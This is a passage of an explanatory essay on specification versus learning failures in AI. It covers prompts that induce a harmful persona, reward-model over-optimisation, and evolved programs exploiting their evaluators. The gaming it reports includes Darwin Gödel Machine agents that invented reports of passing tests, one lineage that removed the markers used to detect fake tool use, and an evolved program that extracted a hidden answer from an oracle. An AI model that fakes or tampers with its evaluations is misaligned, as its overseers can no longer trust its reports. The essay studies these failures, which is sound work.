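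Behaviour on unfamiliar data is another reason for doubt, because a standard numerical algorithm should work on any suitable problem. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on linear problems and found it more brittle than gradient descent when the outputs came from a different distribution. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a "cliff-shaped" collapse under distribution shift, in settings where ordinary least squares stays exact or gets worse only gradually. It attributes this partly to attention concentrating on a small part of the prompt. However, the single simplified layer kept matching gradient descent when von Oswald and colleagues changed the scale of its inputs, so the disagreement may come partly from the difference between that layer and a full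 transformer.

Training may not produce the same algorithm each time. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that outputs the exact least-squares solution, and finds signs that models from separate training runs compute it differently. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Users therefore can't calculate what a model will learn from a prompt by treating the prompt as a dataset for a known algorithm.

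### From harmless facts to harmful answers

Examples in a prompt can also change behaviour far beyond the task they show, much as fine-tuning on insecure code made models malicious in general. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide a way to predict when a model will take on a character. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an assistant saying whether it would make certain statements, with answers that fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They then asked about another statement. Their model is the Bayesian one again, written with logarithms:

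log odds of the persona = log prior odds + evidence from the examples

The evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The probability of an answer that fits the persona therefore rises slowly at first, then suddenly, and then levels off. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's behaviour on held-out data. When the researchers instead pushed the model's internal activity towards the persona, the curve shifted as if the prior odds had changed.

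The test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so these results don't show whether a persona spreads to other topics. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested that in the paper *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. Their prompts contained questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. Each answer was true and harmless, and none identified him on its own. The researchers then asked the model who it was, and separately asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the unrelated answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

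With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. After about ten, it did so consistently, and its alignment score had fallen from 92 to 53. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, scoring 70 to 80 after 32 facts, compared with 20 to 30 for Llama. The five unrelated questions exaggerate the effect somewhat, since Llama's score fell only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

A simple calculation shows how a few harmless facts could have such an effect. Suppose the odds against the persona start at 4,096 to 1, and Hitler would be four times as likely as an ordinary assistant to give each answer. Six answers multiply the odds in favour of the persona by 4⁶ = 4,096, which makes the odds even. Ten answers make the odds 256 to 1 in favour. This calculation treats the facts as independent, which overstates how fast evidence accumulates in Bigelow and colleagues' model.

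Like the insecure-code dataset, the facts are a partial specification. If we judge the models only as text predictors, their answers are reasonable, since a speaker with Hitler's biography will probably go on speaking as Hitler. In that case, the failure lies in the prompt. But developers had also trained these models to act as helpful assistants, and the prompt contained no instruction to stop. The models therefore failed to keep to what they had learned in that later training.

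*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models as still contested, and this result bears on that question. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the harmful persona must already have been available in the model. This supports the view that narrow fine-tuning strengthens an existing character, although it doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way. Berczi and colleagues think prompting and fine-tuning both add to the same log odds. However, even with 90 examples, prompts had essentially no effect when they used three other datasets from the earlier fine-tuning research, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. The researchers suggest that these datasets don't point to a character as coherent and familiar as a famous person.

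If the log odds do add up, good examples in a prompt should be able to counteract bad fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then gave it prompts in which an assistant, speaking as an AI, answered similar questions. The examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the fine-tuning data, but only 14% after five.

The effect of corrective examples also depends on which questions they cover. The researchers fine-tuned another copy to show the persona only when a question had a special tag. Corrective examples with the tag reduced the persona's rate on tagged questions from 60% to zero. Corrective examples without the tag raised that rate to 72%, perhaps because they reinforced the pattern of ordinary behaviour on untagged questions.

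## What can go wrong when an agent searches instead of learning?

A trained policy gets its behaviour from training, but a planner works out what to do at the moment it has to act, by comparing possible plans. It needs a world model M, which predicts the outcome of each plan, and a goal G, which scores outcomes. It then searches the set A of possible plans for the one with the highest score:

a* = argmax_{a ∈ A} G(M(a))

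Suppose a company writes a planner for its delivery vans. The written goal is to arrive as early as possible, the map gives exact travel times, and the planner checks every route.

| Route | Travel time | The company's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past a school at closing time | 18 minutes | unacceptable |
| Ring road | 22 minutes | best |
| Town centre | 30 minutes | acceptable |

The planner sends the van past the school. It learned nothing from data, its map is correct and no route is faster, so the fault must be in the goal. Wentworth's claim that full optimisation leaves only specification failures is easy to accept here, because there are no training situations to dispute.

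If the company adds a rule against passing the school at closing time, the same planner takes the ring road. It can still go wrong if its map omits roadworks, because it is then relying on a false assumption about the world. It can also go wrong if it checks only some routes, misses the ring road and goes through the town centre. Most practical planners have too many possible plans to check them all, and many learn their goal or world model from data.

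### When better search gives worse translations

Neural translation systems have to search too. The network gives a probability to each possible next token, and the score of a whole translation y of a sentence x is

log P(y | x) = Σ_j log P(y_j | y_1, …, y_{j−1}, x)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems therefore use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few highest-scoring candidates at each step.

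*Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes two causes of bad output. In a search error, the program misses the highest-scoring translation. In a model error, the network scores a worse translation above a better one. To measure how often beam search makes search errors, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the true highest-scoring translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. Each extra token lowers a translation's score, so their program could discard any partial translation that scored below a complete one, along with every translation that begins with it.

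The table compares exact search with beam search and with greedy search, which keeps a single candidate. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a human one.

| Search method | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Exact search made no search errors, meaning that it always found the highest-scoring translation. But for more than half of the sentences, that translation was useless because it was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence marker.

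An empty translation can be more likely than a full one because a full translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more likely. Beam search usually misses the empty translation because at least ten words are more likely than the end marker at the first step. It drops the empty candidate before the probabilities of the full translations fall below it. Wider beams keep more candidates, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that they gave translations that were too short.

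One common remedy is to divide the score by the length of the translation. Stahlberg and Byrne tested it on about half of the sentences, since exact search became much slower, and got these BLEU scores:

| | Original score | Score divided by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Better search lowers the result by almost ten points under the original score and makes no real difference under the adjusted one. The best result in the table comes from a bad objective combined with an incomplete search. The two mistakes offset each other, much as they did in the heater that kept the room at 20 degrees.

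How the objective went wrong is less clear. Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the failure to the network, which they think fails to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. But the rule of choosing the most probable translation could fail even with a perfect network. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 equally good translations, and 0.1% of the training examples are blank by mistake. A perfect network would give the blank a probability of 0.001 and each good translation about 0.0001. A translation sampled from those probabilities would be good 99.9% of the time, but the most probable one would be blank. The network is probably still part of the problem, since a larger and more carefully optimised one gave its best score to the empty translation for only 25.8% of the sentences.

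### Is a search failure a learning failure?

A search error is a gap between the written objective and the result, so it belongs with learning failures and doesn't need a third category. It resembles optimisation error in learning theory, where training stops short of the lowest loss.

When a van planner checks too few routes, "learning failure" is a misleading name for the fault. More varied training data would not help, because the planner needs more computing time or a better search algorithm. "Search failure" is a clearer name for this subtype of learning failure. A search failure is unusually easy to prove, because it takes only one plan that scores higher than the one the planner chose.

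### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to search with a language model. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

Suppose that a reward model is right about 99% of responses but gives its top score to a rare kind of persuasive nonsense.

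| Response | Share of responses | True quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 29% | 8 | 8 |
| Persuasive nonsense | 1% | 0 | 10 |

The nonsense wins whenever it appears among the n responses, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Chance of choosing nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 8% | 8.0 | 7.2 |
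| 100 | 63% | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A little search helps, because it finds good responses more often. A lot of search finds the scorer's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying people to judge huge numbers of responses. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the people. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then chose responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores. The gold score rose and then fell, following

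R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far selection has moved from the model's usual responses. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when n is about 147 and falls to 0.66 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

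Gao and colleagues think true quality falls because heavy selection picks out responses unlike those the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. More search then still improves the chosen response, though by less than its score suggests.

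### Later work on over-optimisation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. They also prove a limit on every method of choosing responses with such a model. In the worst case, the loss of true reward is at least

¼ √(C ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's usual responses. C measures how rare the desired responses are, and equals 16 if the language model produces the desired response one time in 16. With ε² = 0.01, the loss is then at least 0.1. Because C and ε² are multiplied together, the same scoring error does more damage when the search has to look for something rarer.

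Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that under certain conditions true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Designers who can measure true quality on a sample of responses can use the theorem to find the best n.

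Another remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A large prediction error indicates an unusual response, so they subtracted the error from the score. They also tried choosing the most typical response regardless of score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small language model.

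| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 | Typicality only, n = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top choice among 512 responses was almost always wrong. Typicality alone beat typicality combined with the reward model on both tests that the small network had not been trained for.

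How much search a scorer can support also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable gain:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is d² from above. Once K exceeds log M, more search brings no benefit. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and n up to 8,192, fit the predicted dependence on M well, but for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fits about equally well.

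So whether a scorer is a good objective depends on how much the agent searches. In the example with persuasive nonsense, "choose the highest-scoring of 8 responses" is a decent specification, but with the same reward model, "choose the highest-scoring of 1,000" is a terrible one. Designers have to validate the scorer together with the amount of search.

### Is a learned scorer an objective or a solution?

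Khalaf and colleagues give "goal misgeneralization" as another name for reward hacking, and note that other researchers have studied it as "misspecification". The first term describes a learning failure and the second a specification failure. Both can be right because a learned scorer is produced by training and then serves as the objective for the search.

| Process | Written objective | Produced system |
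| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the scorer | preference labels | the scorer |
| Choosing a response | the scorer | the chosen response |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model defines what is good, so the labels used to train the proxy are correct and the proxy's mistakes are learning failures. When best-of-n selection uses the proxy, the same mistakes become faults in the objective. The selection itself makes no error, because it always picks the sample with the highest proxy score.

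For the system as a whole, it makes most sense to count the scorer as part of the solution. The labels are the last thing people supplied, so if the labels were right, the system failed to learn from them. Designers can respond by collecting more labels, especially for unusual responses that score highly. If the labels were wrong, the specification was at fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, and note that their own experiments leave out this source of error.

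A company that downloads a finished reward model may have no access to the labels or to the people who gave them. The reward model is that company's written objective, and the company has to check it against its own intent as it would any other specification.

### When a better world model makes things worse

Suppose the van company's old map leaves out the street past the school. With the original goal of arriving as early as possible, the planner takes the ring road, which is what the company wants. When an update adds the missing street, the planner starts sending vans past the school, so the more accurate map leads to a worse outcome.

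Ngo and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen when an agent learns both a world model and a reward model, and the reward model is biased. Their example of an agent that learns both is PlaNet. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way.

They class this as goal misgeneralization, which fits the view that a learned reward model is part of the solution. The environment has its own reward function, and the agent's reward model is an attempt to learn it. But "learning failure" then covers errors in both the reward model and the world model, and designers can't tell from the label which to repair first. Repairing only the world model could do harm, so designers would need to check the reward model before improving the agent's predictions.

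Search also tends to pick out errors in the world model. Suppose that 100 routes all take 30 minutes, and that the map's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The fastest-looking route will appear to take about 25 minutes, because the largest underestimate among 100 routes averages 2.5 standard deviations. The van will nearly always arrive later than the planner predicts, even though the map is right on average.

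### Agents that search over programs

AI agents now do this kind of search over computer programs. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that enter past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a task. The agent keeps a collection of programs, and a language model repeatedly drafts, debugs or improves them. Each program trains a machine learning model and measures its performance on validation data, which the agent has held back from training. After 24 hours, the agent submits the program with the highest validation score. Whether it earns a medal depends on how that program's model performs on separate test data.

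One agent's validation score kept rising throughout its 24-hour run, while its test score levelled off and even fell slightly. To locate the problem, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use the test scores, which are normally hidden. Using them only to choose the final program raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the four agents, this worked as well as using the test scores throughout the search, and for the other two it gave more than 60% of the benefit of doing so. The agents had often found better programs than the ones they submitted.

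These gains somewhat overestimate what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also rewards programs that were lucky on the test data. Luck affects validation scores too. If 1,000 programs are each 80% accurate, and their errors on 1,000 validation examples are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear to be about 84% accurate, so it can outscore a program that is really 82% accurate.

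Overfitting to the validation examples is a specification failure if the written objective is the validation score, because the agent submits the program that scores best. In learning theory, it would count as estimation error, which is a learning failure, because the validation examples are only a sample of the cases that matter. Gao and colleagues suggest that overfitting in general is a special case of over-optimising a proxy, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

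A later experiment suggests that sample size was not the main problem. In these agents, each program included its own procedure for computing its validation score. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reproduced the decline with this setup and then changed how programs were scored. They divided the data once, hid the validation labels from the agent and ran the evaluation outside its control. They also reserved a separate set of examples for the final choice of program. The table gives the agent's average percentile among human competitors.

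| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the agent's own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final program by its search score instead of its score on the untouched set made only a marginal difference. If the agent had been memorising the validation examples, choosing by search score should have worked much worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead blame inconsistent evaluation, including lucky data splits and bugs that gave programs perfect scores. Their new setup also prevents an agent from gaming its own measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing noise and how much from preventing gaming.

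The first condition for a clean split is that the written objective can be identified separately from the system produced. The original arrangement didn't meet this condition because the program contained the code that scored it, so a bug in that code was a fault in both the objective and the system. Moving the evaluation outside the agent separates the two again, and a bad program with a high score then points to a fault in the evaluation.

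A hidden validation set can still become less reliable with repeated use. Kästner warns about this for test sets, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) raises the same concern about research agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw little sign of the problem within 72 hours, but they don't rule it out for agents with more computing power.

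## Where do evolved systems go wrong?

A research agent that keeps a collection of programs and builds on the best ones works much like an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs and repeats three steps. It makes altered copies of some candidates (variation), tests them (evaluation), and chooses the parents of the next generation (selection).

In artificial evolution, a researcher writes a fitness function that scores each candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, where people decide which animals to mate. The fitness function is the written objective, and the evolved design is the produced system. Because the two are separate and the function can score designs nobody expected, the split should work about as well here as in reinforcement learning.

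Natural selection has no written fitness function. Some organisms leave more descendants than others, and their inherited traits become more common. Researchers can set up the same process in a computer by letting programs copy themselves and compete for memory or processing time.

### Falling creatures and twitching swimmers

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time. This is a specification failure like the boat in the lagoon, because falling was a good way to score. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

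Repairing a fitness function can open a new loophole. Another researcher, Krcah, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. This time some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air.

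Sims also evolved swimmers. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using an approximation that became inaccurate for fast movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. This was a specification failure if the written objective was the speed that the simulator reported, which the creatures achieved, and a learning failure if it was speed under the real laws of physics, which they did not. Jackson and Zave's model of requirements describes the fault better than either label, as a false assumption by Sims that the simulator obeyed the laws of physics.

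People can disagree sharply about such cases. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. After the physicists patched the model, the algorithm found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

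### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, programs that copy themselves. An organism that performed certain tasks could run faster and so copy sooner. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

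Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Like the imagined AI in the pull-request quiz, they behaved well under test and differently afterwards, but without any plan, because mutants that happened to pause during the test survived it.

The specification failed if the written objective was "do not copy faster than your parent in the test environment", because the organisms met it. They did not meet the objective if it was "do not copy faster than your parent anywhere". Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the real ones, a repair that suits either description.

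That removed the distribution shift, but copying rates still rose because the organisms had begun to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in a single test. Ten tests would reduce its chance of looking slow every time to 0.1%, but an organism that performed the tasks one time in 20 would still look slow in all ten about 60% of the time. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

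### Patches that remove the feature

GenProg evolves patches for faulty programs and scores each patch by the number of tests the patched program passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial on a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. A complete specification of sorting would also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

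In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others. The empty list games the tests, but deleting the files is closer to reward tampering because it interferes with the process that produces the score.

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined those patches.

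| Standard | Defects with a patch that met it |
| --- | --- |
| GenProg's acceptance scripts | 55 |
| Correct output on every test input | 18 |
| Correct repair | 2 |

The number fell from 55 to 18 because some of the scripts checked only whether the program exited normally and ignored its output. Of the 110 patches that gave correct output on the test inputs, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Some of these deletions removed useful features or created security holes. The figure of 2 out of 105 is a little unfair, since 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes by the developers to what the program did.

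Qi and colleagues tried better tests, the obvious remedy for what so far looks like a specification failure. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects, but it produced no patches.

They suggest two explanations, both on the learning side. The first is that GenProg could not express the right repairs. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. In learning theory, this would be approximation error. The second is that the fitness function gave the search almost no guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a patch either passed that test or scored no better than the original program.

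The weak tests had therefore hidden how weak the search was. A later system, Prophet, learned from human programmers' patches which kinds of change tend to be correct, and used this to rank candidates from a larger search space. It correctly repaired 14 of the defects. Part of the remedy was a better inductive bias, which helped Prophet choose among patches with the same test results.

### When a language model writes the mutations

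Older evolutionary algorithms usually make random changes. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites promising programs instead. The user provides a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which serves as the fitness function.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in the evaluators. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks only whole numbers, x(x − 1)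 passes even though it equals −0.25 at x = 0.5.

Another loophole appeared in a game where the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The program could pay to ask questions of an "oracle", a cheap language model that was given the function and instructed not to reveal it. Some phrasings made the oracle repeat the function in its answer. The best programs then became better at getting the oracle to reveal the function, rather than at working it out. Georgiev and colleagues closed this loophole by restricting the oracle's answers to "yes" and "no".

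A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a less clear case. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. For n = 36 that is 45 tiles, compared with 70 for an easy construction. AlphaEvolve's instructions were to find a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for perfect squares and unreliable for other values.

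This is a specification failure if the written objective is the evaluation function alone, but a learning failure if the objective includes the prompt, because the prompt correctly specified all n. Gopher's redundant question raised the same difficulty, but here the prompt affects which programs the language model proposes, while the evaluation function affects which programs survive. No program was discarded for doing badly at n = 37, so the designers should first add other values of n to the evaluation.

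A more faithful fitness function can also be harder to optimise. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touch. Counting the touching cylinders would have measured this directly, but they got better results sooner with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which showed whether a failed arrangement was nearly right. Designers who use a smoother score like this have to check that it still favours the solution they want, as with a surrogate loss.

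### Finding out what to ask for

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, who set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Programs that exploited the evaluator were common. One defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a program can still exploit an evaluator that relies on the list length the program reports.

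The mathematicians usually started with a rough description of their problem and expected to revise it after seeing what AlphaEvolve did. One wanted to find a small set of planes that together cut through certain edges. The score was a poor measure of progress, so the mathematician considered giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but noted that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would guide the search while still favouring complete solutions.

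Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking", because people discover part of their intent by running experiments. This complicates the split. Suppose a mathematician sees a result, dislikes it, and only then realises that she wants to exclude such cases. If she had wanted this all along without noticing, the specification failed. If she has changed her mind, the specification may have matched her original intent. The proof that every failure falls on at least one side of the split compares the specification and the program with one fixed R, so it does not apply when her intent changes.

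### How one bad score can spread

Evolution can make a single scoring mistake much worse, since high-scoring candidates become parents. Suppose 99 honest programs each score 1, one program exploits a bug to score 99, and the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score. The bad program will then produce half of the next generation. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that tries to prevent this. After a program passes evaluation, a second AI agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this inspection cannot become parents. The second agent's judgment becomes part of the written objective, so its mistakes become mistakes in the objective.

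The language model that proposes changes may also have access to the answers. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can improve the software around an AI agent, such as its instructions and tools. To diagnose failures, the model may read the expected answers to validation tasks, so it could copy them into the agent instead of improving it. *Evo-Bench* lets the model edit only the agent's software and the model's own workspace, and keeps the scoring code elsewhere. It also had to guard against models that searched the web for the benchmark's answers and models that tried to evade that safeguard.

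A gap between score and intent can arise without an obvious trick. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers recommend starting with a small run and finding out why results on held-out measures lag behind the score that AlphaEvolve optimises before moving to a large one.

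### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents built on language models with fixed parameters. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and scores the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent.

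Instead of running tests, the agents sometimes wrote out a command and an invented report that every test had passed. In its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, presents this as hacking the reward function. That seems doubtful by Byrnes's standard, which requires the bad behaviour to earn a high reward. The fake log misled the agent, which later treated its changes as tested. Zhang and colleagues trace the behaviour to the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to invent tool use when its input became very long, so selection did not create the fault.

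The researchers then made honest tool use the objective, with a maximum score of 2. They had the software insert markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points.

| Agent | Score | What its lineage did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 1.67 | improved the records of tool use and tried ways to remove invented results |
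| 114 | 2.00 | stopped recording the markers |

Agent 114 still fabricated tool use, but the checking program could no longer detect it. The researchers had hidden this program from the agents, and found that such cheating was more frequent when it was visible. But the code that inserted the markers was part of the agent, so the agent could edit part of the system used to evaluate it. As with the research agents that computed their own validation scores, the written objective was no longer separate from the produced system.

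The researchers had also told the agents not to change the markers. If that instruction is part of the written objective, the learning failed, because agent 114 violated it. But selection used only the score, and if the score is the whole objective, agent 114 met it perfectly.

### Birth control and the missing objective

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth applies the split to human evolution. He treats reproductive success in our ancestors' environment as the objective that evolution optimised. Wanting birth control did not reduce reproduction then, because none was available, but it does now. He calls this a specification failure because success in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for success in the modern one.

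Masturbation, by contrast, was possible throughout human evolution. Wentworth presumes that it wasted a little reproductive effort and that a fully optimised human would not do it. Evolution therefore fell short of its objective, which makes this a learning failure.

| | Effect on reproduction in the ancestral environment | If the objective is reproduction in that environment | If the objective is reproduction in any environment |
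| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth control | none | specification failure | learning failure |
| Masturbation | probably a small cost | learning failure | learning failure |

The last column follows Ngo and Hubinger, who leave the training situations out of the objective. Reproduction is still easy to count in the modern world, and people who use birth control score low, so the contrast between the two examples disappears. CoinRun raised the same difficulty, but it had reward code that one could look up, and natural selection has none.

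Evolution has no designer, so nobody intended humans to reproduce. Wentworth uses reproductive success in the current environment as R. This analogy is useful for thinking about AI, but reproductive success is a standard a researcher might use to judge evolution, not a goal that evolution had.

### Genes that favour themselves

Wentworth gives a different biological case as the prototype of a true inner alignment failure. In sexual reproduction, a gene variant carried in one copy normally passes to half of the offspring. Some variants cause themselves to be passed to more than half, and can spread even if they reduce the number of offspring.

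Suppose that a rare variant passes to 90% of a carrier's offspring, but carriers have 20% fewer offspring. In a stable population, a couple has two surviving offspring on average, so a couple with one carrier has 1.6. The number of carriers in the next generation is

1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44

for each carrier in this one, so the variant spreads. With fair inheritance, the number would be 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the variant would die out.

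Wentworth calls this hacking the selection process, which assumes that the objective is the organism's reproduction. If the objective is to copy the gene, the variant succeeds. Reward tampering raised the same kind of question, but designers could settle it there by stating which objective they meant.

### Does natural selection maximise anything?

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether natural selection has an objective, even in a loose sense. The biologist Alan Grafen has argued that it leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, which counts both an organism's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he looks for exact mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and the maximisation of inclusive fitness. Critics, including the philosophers Samir Okasha and Jonathan Birch,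 reply that such links do not show that selection will bring a population to the maximum.

Sickle-cell disease illustrates the difficulty. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do best because it protects them from malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. Suppose that the chances of surviving to have children are 90% with no copies, 100% with one and 20% with two. Selection then brings the variant to a stable share of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11% of the copies of this gene in the population. At that share, only about 20% of babies have exactly one copy. Having one copy cannot become universal, because when both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children will have one too.

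Someone who thinks selection maximises fitness can reply that inheritance limits the available outcomes, much as a small family of functions limits a learning system. This reply is harder to defend for the variant that favours itself, because selection for it lowers the average number of offspring, even though a population without the variant would have more.

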